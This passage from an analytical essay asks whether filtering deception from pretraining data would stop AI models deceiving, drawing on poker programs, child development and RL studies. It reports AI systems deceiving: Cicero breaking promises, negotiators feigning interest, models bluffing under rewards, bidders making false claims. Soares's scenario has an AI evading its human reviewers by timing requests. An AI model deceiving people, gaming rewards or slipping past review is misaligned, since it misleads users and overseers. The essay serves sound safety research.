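But if the opponent folds to every bet, she could also win 100 by betting with a worthless hand. If she bets with every hand, though, the opponent should always call. She then wins 200 half the time and loses 100 half the time, which again averages 50. The best policy lies in between. If she bets with a share b of her worthless hands, her average gain is

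50 + 50b if the opponent always folds, and

100 − 50b if the opponent always calls.

| Share of worthless hands she bets | Gain if the opponent folds | Gain if the opponent calls | Gain she can count on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| A quarter | 62.5 | 87.5 | 62.5 |
| Half | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| All | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Betting half her worthless hands earns 75 whatever the opponent does. She can't improve on this against a good opponent, because he can hold her to 75 by calling half of her bets.

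The derivation uses the rules, some averages, and the assumption that the opponent will respond to a pattern, with no reference to lying. A footballer can use the same method to work out how often to aim a penalty to the left, so a model would still learn it from a corpus without any deceit. The filtered model might never have seen the word "bluff", but it could recommend betting with half of the worthless hands.

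It is debatable whether this is deception. Before the bet, the opponent thinks there is a 50% chance that he faces an unbeatable hand. Two thirds of her bets come from unbeatable hands, so after a bet he should raise that to 67%. When her hand is worthless, the bet has moved him toward a false belief, and she profits if he acts on it. But he may know her policy and be right about the odds.

The game also leaves out most of what makes lying difficult. It has only two hands, two moves for each player and known payoffs. Someone lying to her manager about why a report is late has to choose among many excuses without knowing how likely he is to believe any of them. So a model could derive the idea of misleading someone from harmless text, but that alone wouldn't make it good at lying.

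### Where models get their procedures

A real model might solve the game only because it had read hundreds of poker guides. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated this sort of possibility in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* by tracing models' answers back to their training text. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and a sample of 5 million passages from their shared training corpus. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 simple mathematics questions, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

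For each passage, the team estimated how much the probability of an answer would have changed if the model had not trained on that passage. Retraining without the passage would measure this exactly, but that was impractical for millions of passages, so they used a mathematical approximation. Then they searched the 500 most influential passages for each answer.

Those passages contained the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one. They contained answers to the mathematical questions twice for the smaller model and never for the larger one. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the team found answers to individual steps in lower-ranked passages, so the answers weren't simply missing from the sample.

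The influential passages for mathematics tended to demonstrate a method. For 20 questions about the slope of a line, the top 100 passages included code or equations for calculating slopes in 16 cases with the smaller model and in all 20 with the larger one. Passages that influenced one slope question tended to influence the others similarly, whereas the influential passages for most factual questions differed from one question to the next.

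This is a problem for a filter that works by removing examples. A model that never read the name of the tallest mountain probably couldn't supply it. But removing every page that contains 3 × 7 = 21 would hardly stop a model from multiplying, because it could learn how from other multiplication examples.

Whether the same is true of deception depends on whether misleading someone is a new type of problem or another example of a type the model already knows. Ruis and colleagues found that a passage's influence usually carried over between questions of the same type but not between types. For example, a passage that helped with slopes did not reliably help with equations.

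There is a fair case for the second answer. A teacher correcting a pupil works out what the pupil believes, decides what he should believe instead, and chooses words to change his mind. A liar takes the same steps to instill a false belief. But a liar also has to plan for the listener checking the story and finding it untrue, and a model that had read only about honest teachers might never have learned to do this. The study covers only simple mathematics, so it can't settle the question.

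It also covers only a sample of the training text. If the models depended on rare passages outside the sample, removing a few pages could do more damage than the results suggest. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because the influential passages they found were so obviously relevant.

Other experiments indicate that some reasoning ability can come from data with no subject at all. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that first training models on abstract sequences generated by algorithms improved their later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) reports that particular kinds of these sequences strengthen particular reasoning abilities. No classifier would flag such data as deceitful. These abilities are algorithmic, though, and a model would still have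 to learn from text what people believe and how they react.

### Filling in a missing fact from scattered hints

A model can sometimes recover facts from other text, though they are harder to recover than procedures. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could infer a fact that a developer had censored if hints remained scattered across many documents. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of distance and direction between known cities and places with made-up names, such as "City 50337" for Paris. No single statement was enough to identify the hidden city, and every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from it.

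The team then asked the model what City 50337 was, without showing it any of the training statements or letting it reason in writing. Across five hidden cities, the model named the city correctly 56% of the time on average. It could also answer questions about the city's country and its typical food.

In a harder task, each training document reported only one or a few flips of a biased coin. Distinguishing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips at a 90% confidence level. The fine-tuned models weren't very accurate when asked for the bias, but the researchers could use the probabilities a model gave to the two answers to tell which coin it had trained on in 22 of 24 cases. The models had evidently combined evidence from many documents.

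The models did worse when the hidden structure was more complicated. In one task, the training examples came from a mixture of two unnamed mathematical functions. The models beat the team's baseline at identifying the pair, but still did poorly. The city task also used about 5,000 statements for each hidden place, although the team didn't try to find the smallest number that would work. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that models of the time were unlikely to make such inferences in situations that matter for safety. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where they compared the two. Both models are now old, so the results are good evidence that such inference is possible, but weaker evidence of how well a current model would do it.

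A corpus filtered to remove deceit might still contain hints of it, because deceit has shaped so much of ordinary life. Banks ask customers for two forms of identification, wills need witnesses, and shops require receipts for refunds. Pages describing these rules don't have to mention fraud, but the rules make little sense unless people sometimes make false claims. A developer who removed those pages too would lose a great deal of text about banking, law and shopping.

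The experiment also did not let the models reason in writing, which is their best tool. With written reasoning, a model can make an inference when it meets a problem and doesn't have to make it during training. The betting game takes only a few lines of algebra. A monitor could read such reasoning, as Rathi and Radford hoped, but it would have to recognize deception even if the reasoning never used the word.

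### Honest children who learned about beliefs

The most direct evidence that modelling other people's beliefs can lead to lying comes from small children. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) trained three-year-olds to reason about what other people think, then checked whether they lied.

The researchers first needed children who hadn't begun to lie. The Association for Psychological Science describes their test in *Understanding Others’ Thoughts Enables Young Kids to Lie*. Each child hid a candy under one of two cups while a researcher's eyes were closed. The researcher then asked where it was and chose the cup the child pointed to, so the child could keep the candy only by pointing to the wrong cup. Children needed ten candies to win a favourite sticker. The team selected 42 children who pointed to the right cup in all ten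 rounds.

They randomly assigned these children to two kinds of training, with six sessions on alternate days. One group learned about beliefs. In one exercise, a child saw a pencil box, guessed that it held pencils, and found that it held something else. The child then had to say what another person would think was inside. The other group learned about physical concepts such as quantity.

After the training, children in the first group "began to deceive consistently" when they played the game again. Children in the second group were significantly less likely to lie. The difference lasted for more than a month.

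In the pencil box exercise, someone holds a false belief about the box, but nobody is trying to mislead anyone. A description of the exercise could therefore remain in a corpus after a developer had removed every depiction of deceit, as could many other stories about honest misunderstandings. Some children who had practised on such cases went on to deceive without being taught to.

The children differed from a filtered model, though, because they had spent three years among people who presumably told the occasional lie. The game also gave them a reason to lie and a chance to discover that it worked. Some of the learning evidently came from playing it. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Advanced theory of mind and children’s prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood*, note that the comparison children also lied more as Ding's team repeated the game over six days, although they still lied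 less than the others.

Gao and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 children aged nine and ten, none of whom had told a polite lie when given a disappointing present. After four weekly lessons on what characters in stories were thinking, the trained children were more likely than a comparison group to pretend they liked the present. The effect had faded six months later. This is weaker evidence about filtering because the filter would have removed one of the stories, which was about a double bluff.

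Some evidence points the other way. Zhao, Shang and colleagues (2021), in *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function*, tested 97 children three times, about four months apart. Understanding false beliefs did not predict how the children's lying developed. The useful predictors were self-control, understanding that people want different things, and understanding who has had access to a piece of knowledge. Gao and colleagues also cite two reviews that found belief modelling and lying to be only weakly correlated.

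These results weaken the claim that understanding false beliefs is the one missing ingredient, but they don't make filtering much easier. Text in which people want different things, or don't know what is in a closed box, is at least as common as text about false beliefs, and no filter for deceit would remove it.

### How harmless habits of thought could combine

None of this evidence concerns a model that has a reason to deceive the people in charge of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, considers that case in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). He argues against developers who expect to train deception out of an AI system by penalizing it. He doesn't discuss filtering, but his reasoning applies to any method that tries to keep deceptive ideas out of a system without reducing its general intelligence.

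His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. In many situations, deceiving the operators would help an AI system achieve what it is trying to do. This is a fact about the situation, whatever concepts the system has.
2. A useful system has general ways of finding and exploiting facts that help it. It looks for obstacles, for example, and restates a hard problem in an easier form.
3. Developers can train the system to abandon thoughts that look deceptive.
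4. As its general methods improve, the system can combine them in new ways, and some combinations will exploit the fact in step 1 without any single step looking deceptive.
5. Developers can't prevent this by removing the general methods, because the system needs them for its ordinary work.

Soares illustrates the argument with an AI system that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Long instructions cause delays because the human operators stop to review them. The system has learned to avoid any thought about evading review, so it can't consider the cause directly. It notices a pattern in the delays, but its thinking stalls whenever it looks into them. It then applies a general method that it also uses for strategy games and for routing data, which is to translate the problem into an abstract network of points and connections. The operators become points in the network, with numbers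 for how carefully each one tends to check. A search finds a solution, which is to wait for a particular weekday and send about a dozen much smaller requests first. The system can now get past its reviewers without having had the thought it was trained to avoid.

Soares's system has learned to recognize and avoid deceptive thoughts, so it needs an indirect route. Filtering doesn't give a model this aversion. A filtered model would know fewer tricks, but it would also have less reason to reject a deceptive plan. Even if it had never read about deceit, it could reason directly about how to avoid the delays, and might treat a well-timed request as good scheduling.

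Soares calls the story fanciful and unlikely, and expects real systems to think in stranger ways. An early reader, Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, asked why the system would turn to an abstract network when there should be something more mundane that its training had failed to block. Soares agreed that the question was fair. If anything, Xu's point makes the outlook for filtering worse, since a mundane route would be easier to find.

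The bigger weakness is that the argument depends so heavily on its first step. If a system has no aims that deception would serve, its general methods won't lead it to deceive. Soares names building such a system as one of two solutions. The other is to ensure that the system never combines its methods to deceive, which he thinks would require a far better understanding of its thinking than developers seem to expect. Filtering wouldn't achieve either, because it doesn't change whether deceiving the operators would serve the system's aims, and it leaves the general methods in place.

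The argument is also hard to test. Soares expects that AI systems might be easy to make honest at first, but that honesty training would fail later as their thinking became more abstract. Good results from today's models would therefore be only weak evidence against his argument, but he offers no experiment to support it.

*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, a follow-up post by another writer, gives a real example of the first step. In 2000 the computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying simulated organisms and wanted to limit how fast they replicated. He tested each mutant in isolation and deleted any that replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to pause during the test and resume once they were released. They had no concept of a tester, and the misleading behaviour arose because the test rewarded it. But this took selection over many generations, which is much closer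 to training by reward than to inference from text.

### Planning learned from ordinary text

In *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt proposes two rules for predicting which abilities will appear as models grow. The first is that a future model will probably acquire an ability if it would lower the training loss. The second is that complex ways of solving a problem tend to replace simple ones as models get larger and train on more and better data.

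He applies the first rule to planning. People usually write with some plan in mind, even if it is only how to finish the paragraph, and they also write about people who have plans. A model that can represent those plans will predict the text better, so training it only to predict the next token should still teach it something about planning.

The filter would leave in much of the text that teaches planning, because predicting many stories requires planning but no deceit. For example, a couple organizing a wedding have to book the hall before they send out invitations, and an expedition has to reach its next camp before the weather turns.

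The same rule also implies that the filter would help somewhat. If no text in the corpus depicts a lie, being able to construct one won't directly reduce the loss. By Steinhardt's reasoning, pretraining should still teach the model to plan and to track beliefs, since both help predict honest text, but should give it little practice in combining them to mislead someone.

His account of deception concerns a later stage, when people score a model's answers. He defines deception as fooling or manipulating the supervisor, instead of doing the task, because it earns at least as good a score. Fabricating a fact is risky because a supervisor who notices will score it very low. In his example, a good honest answer scores 6 out of 7, a deceptive answer that goes unnoticed scores 6.5, and one that the supervisor catches scores 1. If the model gets away with deception with probability p, deceiving pays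 when

6.5p + 1(1 − p) > 6,

which requires p to be above 10/11, or about 91%. A model that would succeed 90% of the time does best to stay honest, while one that would succeed 92% of the time does best to deceive at every opportunity. Steinhardt adds that the change would be more gradual in practice, because some lies are easier to get away with than others.

This threshold gives filtering its best chance of making a large difference. Suppose an unfiltered model could deceive its supervisors 94% of the time, and filtering reduced this to 88%. In the simple version of the example, that small loss of skill would turn a model that always deceives into one that never does.

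The effect could disappear just as quickly. A slightly more capable next model might rise above 91% again, and the developer would have had no warning from the earlier model's behaviour. The threshold also depends on how supervisors react. If they gave a detected lie 3 points instead of 1, deception would be worthwhile above a success rate of 86%, which the filtered model already exceeds. The deceiver's success rate might also rise if supervisors relied on filtered models to spot deceit.

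Steinhardt thought it more likely than not that deception and long-range planning would lead future models to game their rewards. He also acknowledged that an ability might not appear even if it would reduce the loss, because training might stop improving the model first or other abilities might reduce the loss instead. His case is therefore a forecast about incentives, and it depends partly on how developers train a model after pretraining.

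### Being able to lie and being good at it

A defender of filtering can accept all of this and still argue that filtering is worthwhile, because working out from first principles that lying might be useful doesn't make someone good at it. Convincing people takes cultural detail and practice. If filtering keeps a model bad at lying for several years, that could be very valuable, especially if its developers use the time to improve their tests.

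Steinhardt's own post supports this reply. He writes that "Deception often requires data", and he thinks pretraining text contains a lot about politeness and truth, and something about flattery, but relatively little about how to deceive people outright, such as by reasoning about what someone already knows or which sources they are likely to check. If unfiltered text already contains little on these subjects, filtering could leave even less. He expects other data to supply what pretraining text lacks, including the scores that developers collect from people during later training. He also expects more pretraining text to improve a model's grasp of people's beliefs.

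The filter would leave in much of the cultural detail that a model needs to lie convincingly, because a convincing lie resembles the truth and the corpus would still be full of truth. To pass off a message as coming from a school, a model has to know how schools write to parents, and it could learn that from thousands of genuine letters. But it would miss how lies fail. Honest accounts of late deliveries show what a believable excuse sounds like, but not the customer ringing the supplier to check or the driver contradicting the story a week later. Detective novels and trial reports are full of such scenes, and the filter would remove them. A model trained without them might produce a plausible first lie and then handle the follow-up questions badly.

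Children show a similar gap between lying and lying well. *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, a study of cheating and lying at primary school, reviews earlier work that linked telling a lie to understanding that someone can hold a false belief. Keeping later statements consistent with the lie was linked to a harder skill, understanding what one person believes about another person's beliefs. Gao and colleagues put the first self-serving lies at around age two, while the ability to maintain a lie with a plausible cover story improves by primary school.

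That is a delay of several years, but we can't infer a similar delay for a model. Over those years a child's vocabulary, memory and self-control also improve, whereas a large filtered model would already have a good command of language and could keep track of a long conversation. It would lack only what children learn from exposure to deceit. Deception can also be taught quickly. In an experiment reported by Neuroscience News in *Learning to Lie Has Cognitive Benefits*, researchers taught young children to deceive in a game, and "just a few days of instruction" were enough, though the lie was again a simple one.

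The medical experiments offer another way to think about the size of the delay. Rathi and Radford's estimates were a compute slowdown of about 30-fold for document filtering and 7000-fold for replacing single tokens. Suppose a developer quadruples the compute it spends on training every year. To work out how long it would take to make up a slowdown of k, one solves 4ᵗ = k for t:

- for k = 30, t is about 2.5 years
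- for k = 7000, t is about 6.4 years.

Either delay would be worthwhile if it applied to deception, but there are reasons to expect a shorter one. The larger figure depends on token filtering, which works poorly on lies. Both figures also come from models that had lost specialized facts as well as practice. Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models regained fluency in medical prose after very little fine-tuning, and telling a believable story is closer to fluency than to knowing which drug treats which disease.

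The delay would probably vary with the kind of lie. It might be close to zero for a bluff whose payoffs the model can calculate, or for a false excuse that copies the form of a true one. It could be much longer for a deception that has to survive weeks of questions from a suspicious person, because that depends on knowing how suspicious people behave. Carlsmith and others worry most about these longer deceptions, so even a filter that delayed only these might be useful if the delay were long enough. But researchers have no paired models whose lies they could compare, so any figure for the delay has to come from another subject.

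## What later training and the situation at hand would restore

A filter could keep a model bad at lying only if nothing after pretraining taught the model what the filter had removed. But developers usually train a pretrained model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for results, and then give it work that involves people with their own aims. Either the training or the work could teach the model to mislead someone, even if it had never read about deception.

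### How a reward can teach deceit

Reinforcement learning can produce a behaviour without examples of it. The model attempts a task several times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. The grader may be a person, another model or a program that runs tests. If a false statement sometimes scores higher than a true one, false statements become more common.

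Later training can reinforce a false statement that began as an honest mistake. Suppose a model summarizes meetings for a grader who didn't attend them. It wrongly reports that everyone agreed, and the grader prefers this tidy summary to the accurate ones. Training then makes such summaries more likely, and after many rounds the model may regularly report agreements that nobody made.

In their survey of AI deception, Chen, Fang and colleagues trace deceptive tendencies to imitation of training text, rewards that don't match what developers want, and goals that generalize badly to new situations. Filtering pretraining data leaves the model less deceit to imitate, but it doesn't correct a badly chosen reward.

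### Poker programs that had no text to imitate

Poker provides the clearest evidence that reward alone can teach a program to mislead. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook built Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019. Noam Brown, one of its two creators, told Kotaku Australia that Pluribus "does not use any human gameplay data". It started by playing at random and improved over trillions of hands against itself.

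Libratus learned through a variant of counterfactual regret minimization. After each round, a program of this kind works out what every available action would have earned in that situation. For each action a, it keeps a running total called regret:

R(a) = sum over past rounds of (what a would have earned − what the program's strategy earned).

The next time it reaches the same situation, it chooses each action with a probability proportional to that action's total regret, counting negative totals as zero.

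In the betting game described earlier, the program earns nothing when it declines to bet a worthless hand. As long as the opponent folds to every bet, betting would have earned 100, so the regret for betting grows and the program starts to bluff. The opponent learns in the same way and starts to call. Bluffs now lose 100, and the regret for betting falls. Over many rounds, the average strategy approaches the best one, which is to bet half the worthless hands.

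Pluribus's style of play also suggests that it was not imitating people. Carnegie Mellon University points to its "donk betting", ending one betting round with a call and opening the next with a bet. Most human players avoid this because they consider it weak. Pluribus also did not need to study the people it was bluffing. Brown and Sandholm report in *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* that it plays a fixed strategy that does not adapt to its opponents' observed tendencies.

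These programs show that bluffing doesn't have to be learned from examples, but poker is unusually easy to learn this way. A player has only a few kinds of move, and the rules determine who won. Pluribus could play trillions of hands because each one took little computing. Someone inventing an excuse, by contrast, can choose from an enormous number of sentences, and no program could try them all at random.

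### Negotiators that pretended to want things

Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, trained agents to bargain in English. Two agents had to divide five to seven books, hats and balls. Each had its own private values for the items, which totalled 10 points for the whole collection. If they failed to agree, both scored nothing.

The researchers first trained small neural networks to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people. They then used reinforcement learning, in which an agent negotiated 4,086 times with a fixed copy of the imitator and learned from its scores. Some agents also planned ahead by generating 10 possible messages, simulating five continuations of the conversation for each, and sending the message with the highest expected score.

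Lewis and colleagues found cases in which an agent pretended to want an item that was worthless to it, so that it could later "compromise" by giving the item up. For example, an agent that values a book at 4 points and hats at nothing might ask for the hats, then give them up in exchange for the book. The other side may think it has won a concession.

The agents' deception may have come partly from the reward and partly from the human data. Lewis and colleagues write that their agents "learnt to deceive without any explicit human design". They also describe the people in their data as generally honest, and expected the imitation model to rate deceptive messages as unlikely. But nobody had removed the exceptions, and *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* cites the same agents as an example of dialogue systems that can learn deceptive behaviour from human negotiators.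 The agents could have copied a trick from a few people and then used it more often because it earned more reward.

Either way, the agents had read very little. Their word representations were not pretrained, and the negotiations averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words, so the whole collection came to about 290,000 words, roughly the length of three novels. A message such as "I want the hats" is also honest when the speaker wants the hats. No filter would remove it, and an agent can mislead with it by saying it when it doesn't want them.

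Agents with both reinforcement learning and planning had a smaller advantage over people than over the imitator. They averaged 8.3 points to the imitator's 4.2, but only 4.6 to people's 4.2. Only 57% of their negotiations with people ended in a deal, compared with 77% of the imitator's. The trained agents bargained harder, but Lewis and colleagues don't report how often the agents feigned interest or whether it fooled anyone.

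### Cicero, trained on truthful messages

Meta's Diplomacy player, Cicero, is less useful for isolating the effect of reward because its language model had already learned from ordinary internet text. But it is one of the few systems whose developers selected training data for honesty. Park and colleagues report that Meta trained it "on a 'truthful' subset of the dataset" of game messages.

Cicero still misled people. Besides the plot against England and the invented girlfriend, Park and colleagues describe it making an agreement with Russia and then attacking Russia. They found many examples of deception that Meta had not reported. In the game where it plotted against England, Cicero finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up, and Park and colleagues credit its repeated deception with helping it win.

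Cicero's design may explain some of the broken promises. A planning algorithm, separate from the language model, chose its moves. A promise of support could match the plan when Cicero sent it, then become false when the planner found a better move. Selecting truthful messages would not prevent this, because the promise has the same wording whether or not Cicero later keeps it. The plot against England is harder to explain this way, since Cicero had already arranged it with Germany when it offered England protection.

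*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) gives reason to doubt that Cicero was a skilled deceiver. Cicero won 20 of 24 games, each with two to four human players, and the study attributes this to superhuman strategy. The human players could reliably, though not perfectly, tell which players were Cicero, and those who had met it before were better at this. If Cicero won mainly through good moves, its victories don't show that people believed its promises.

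### Language models and graders who cannot check

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied when reinforcement learning teaches language models to bluff. In one task, the model says whether a short computer program is correct or buggy. If it says "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a checker can confirm this. If it says "correct", it is rewarded without a check, since passing some tests can't prove that a program has no bugs. The model is therefore always rewarded when it bluffs by calling a buggy program correct.

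Let b be the payment for "correct", r the payment for finding a real bug, and p the probability that the model's attempt to demonstrate a bug succeeds. On a buggy program, the bluff earns b and the honest attempt earns pr on average. To a first approximation, honesty survives when

pr/b > 1.

One of the coding models had a p of 0.735 before reinforcement learning. If both verdicts earned the same reward, pr/b would be 0.735 and training should teach the model to bluff. To avoid this, the reward for a real bug would have to be at least 1.36 times the reward for "correct".

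Correct programs complicate this. On those, "correct" is the right answer, and rewarding it makes the model more likely to say "correct" about buggy programs too. The fuller condition is

p̃r/b > 1 + κ,

where κ measures this extra push and p̃ is the success rate weighted toward the programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. The push weakens during training as the model settles on its answers for correct programs. A run just above the threshold can therefore become less honest for a while and then recover.

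Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple rule on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run with pr/b above 1 ended with honesty collapsed. Runs below 1 usually collapsed, although some just below it survived because the model got better at honest attempts before bluffing took over. On some of the logic puzzles, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning. The classifier could still identify the right answer after honesty collapsed, so training had changed what the model said without erasing the information it needed to answer truthfully.

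A deception filter would have no obvious way to prevent this kind of bluff, which is one ordinary word. But the experiments use small models, with 1.5 to about 4 billion parameters, and artificial rewards. They also provide little evidence about whether training can produce elaborate lies.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, appeared to have found something more elaborate. Their models had learned through RLHF to select or invent evidence for their answers. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually relies on a reward model trained to predict people's judgements. The team trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%, while the model's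 accuracy barely improved.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a critique published in ICLR Blogposts, attributes much of this to faults in the experiment. Wen and colleagues had cut the stories so short that in about 86–88% of cases the model didn't have enough information to answer. The reward model wasn't given the stories at all. The critics switched to a newer model and restored the missing text, among other changes. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, and higher reward no longer came with lower accuracy.

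The critics tested only one of the three setups and did not repeat the study with human judges. Reward gaming also disappeared when they used the newer model on stories that were still cut short, so the missing text can't be the whole explanation. The critics accept that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead people, but doubt that this experiment shows how strongly models respond to those incentives.

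The disagreement makes sense in terms of pr/b. A model without access to the relevant part of a story has little chance of earning a reward by being right, so sounding right becomes the better strategy. Honesty is the better strategy when the model has that access and the grader can check the answer. The original result is therefore weak evidence about well-run training, but it may be a better guide to tasks that are too hard for the model to do and for its grader to check.

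A model that learns to game one reward may also game others. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward hacking as "highly generalizable", based on recent evidence. If so, learning to bluff in code reviews could make a model more willing to deceive elsewhere, though not necessarily better at it.

### Practice against copies of itself

Language models can also practise strategy against themselves. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a very simple version of poker) and a negotiation game. One model played both sides, so its opponent improved along with it. Rewards came only at the end of each game, and one player's gain was the other's loss.

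Training a 4-billion-parameter model on all three games raised its average score on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning from 34.0% to 44.5%. The model also improved at games it had not trained on, including one called Truth and Deception. The table gives win rates against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The last column shows Pig Dice, a game of chance and judgement, for comparison.

| Model | Truth and Deception | Pig Dice |
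|---|---|---|
| Before game training | 49.6% | 0.2% |
| Trained on tic-tac-toe only | 79.9% | 97.6% |
| Trained on Kuhn poker only | 81.6% | 98.8% |
| Trained on negotiation only | 82.8% | 98.6% |
| Trained on all three games | 84.0% | 99.8% |
| Ordinary post-trained version, no game training | 75.5% | 97.6% |

Most of the rise from 49.6% to 84.0% probably doesn't reflect a gain in deceptive skill. The original model lost almost every game of Pig Dice, so it may not have known how to play a game properly at all. Ordinary post-training alone brought it to 75.5% on Truth and Deception, and training on tic-tac-toe, in which neither player can hide anything, brought it to 79.9%. When the single-game models played one another, the one trained on negotiation won 55.8% of its games of Truth and Deception, which suggests that practice at bargaining gave it a small additional advantage.

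The tic-tac-toe result may matter most for filtering, because a developer could exclude every game with hidden information and still improve the model's performance in a game about deception. Honest work also uses some of the same reasoning. Liu and colleagues found the model calculating expected values in 78% of the games they examined late in training, and in 28% of its solutions to mathematics problems.

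### What a filtered model would bring to training

All of the language models in these later experiments were pretrained on unfiltered text, which included accounts of lying, gambling and haggling. Their behaviour after training with rewards therefore doesn't show what a filtered model would do.

Filtering could make a real difference here, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model produces at least occasionally. The *SPIRAL* experiments used 400 training steps with 128 samples in each, or 51,200 samples in all. If a filtered model tried a particular trick once in 10,000 samples, it would be expected to try it about five times during such a run. If it tried the trick once in a million samples, the chance that the trick would appear even once would be

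1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)⁵¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 5%.

Pluribus could start from random play because it had trillions of hands to find good strategies by chance. A language model trained on tens of thousands of samples has to start with reasonable ideas, most of which come from pretraining. If post-training mostly draws out abilities that a model already has, as Rathi and Radford believe, a model without those ideas might stay honest through a lot of training.

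Filtering would not help against simple bluffs. A filtered model would often say that a program was correct or that it wanted the hats, and training would only have to change when it said so. Even an elaborate deception could develop gradually if each step were rewarded, for example if a small exaggeration worked and the model then had to defend it. But a filtered model might never try deceptions that are rewarded only when complete.

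### What the task itself supplies

Even without further training, a model can get much of what it needs to mislead someone from the task itself. *The Point of No Return* (2026) uses a card game called Bluff, in which players put cards face down and claim they are all of a certain rank. The prompt lists the model's cards, how many its opponent has left, and what happened on recent turns. To lie, the model only has to claim cards it hasn't played.

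Ordinary work can give a model even more of what it needs to deceive someone. Suppose a user asks an assistant to help sell a used car and mentions that the buyer needs one by Friday, wrongly believes this one has had a single owner, and doesn't know how to check. The assistant might maintain that belief with just one sentence about how well "the owner" looked after the car, which it could write without any knowledge of fraud.

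Users can supply techniques as well as facts. In the tests with biology abstracts, filtered models could use information in the prompt, and there is no obvious reason they couldn't do the same with a page about confidence tricks. An agent that can search the web could find such a page itself.

Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, show how much models can do with information from the task. They had six language models bid for contracts in 50 scenarios. Each bidder saw the client's needs and a private profile of its own abilities, costs and limitations. Another language model, GPT-4o, played the client and saw only what the bidders said. Even when the instructions didn't mention deception, every model made at least one false claim in 84% or more of its single-round bids.

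The team then let the bidders learn from experience without further training. After a session, a model read the transcript, wrote down what it had learned and revised its own instructions. After one such revision, Qwen3-Max's win rate in the setting that allowed deception rose from 12% to 56%, and its bids contained more false claims.

GPT-4o also identified the falsehoods. The team found that its judgements agreed well with people's, but a claim that persuades GPT-4o might not persuade a human buyer. The models had ordinary pretraining, so they may also have learned to exaggerate from sales pitches in that data. But a filtered model could read transcripts of lost bids just as easily, and might learn from them that the client kept choosing whoever promised the fastest delivery.

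### The price of putting it back

Restoring biothreat knowledge takes specialist text that is expensive to collect, but someone who wants to teach a model deception can download out-of-copyright novels, court judgments, news reports and game rules.

The fine-tuning experiments give a rough idea of how much text it might take to restore deception. Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed 100,000 tokens to regain fluency in medical prose. If deception were as easy to restore, it would take less than one novel, assuming about 130,000 tokens per novel, or about 16 novels for the version with suppression steps. If deception were as hard to restore as biothreat facts, even 305 million tokens, or about 2,300 novels, might not be enough. But 2,300 old novels are easy to collect, and a more determined attacker could collect many more.

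Practice can also restore deception. Two copies of a model can bargain thousands of times and learn from the results which claims worked, but they can't learn facts about viruses that way.

| | Biothreat knowledge | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Useful text | Specialist papers, often selected by experts | Novels, trial reports, news, game transcripts |
| Practice without such text | Laboratory experiments | Games and negotiations against copies of the model |
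| Check on success | Whether the biology works | Whether the other party believes the claim |
| Example of cost | Over $200,000 for the WMDP datasets and tests | At most about $2,300 in workers' pay for Lewis and colleagues' negotiations |

The last row is only a rough comparison. Lewis and colleagues paid workers $0.15 for each negotiation and a bonus of up to $0.05, and the $2,300 figure is based on both people in every negotiation receiving the full amount. It leaves out the researchers' time, and agents trained on the data learned only to haggle over books, hats and balls. Pluribus's basic strategy cost about $144 to compute, but it covered only poker. Nobody has measured the cost of restoring broad deceptive ability to a filtered model. The evidence suggests that the materials would be cheap, but it doesn't show how quickly a model would learn from them.

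The cost of restoring the ability deters only someone who sets out to restore it. If the developer's own training rewards deception, the money it spends on that training also restores the ability, even though the developer didn't intend this.

### How far developers control the reward

Developers can reply that they choose what reinforcement learning rewards. If they never reward deceit, the model will not learn it from that training, and the benefits of filtering might survive.

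Bottman and Oblomkov's results support this reply for tasks that a program can check. In their logic puzzles, the model can prove either possible answer. When training rewarded only valid proofs, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest throughout. Bottman and Oblomkov also tried giving a large reward for honest answers at first, then reducing it after the model had become better at earning it. On harder puzzles, this kept one model at least 67% honest. Without the large initial reward, the same model's honesty fell to between 4% and 15%, and had recovered to at most 47% after 160 steps.

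When honesty was rewarded even more, at a pr/b of 3, both coding models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. A developer therefore has to find the right balance and keep adjusting it as the model improves.

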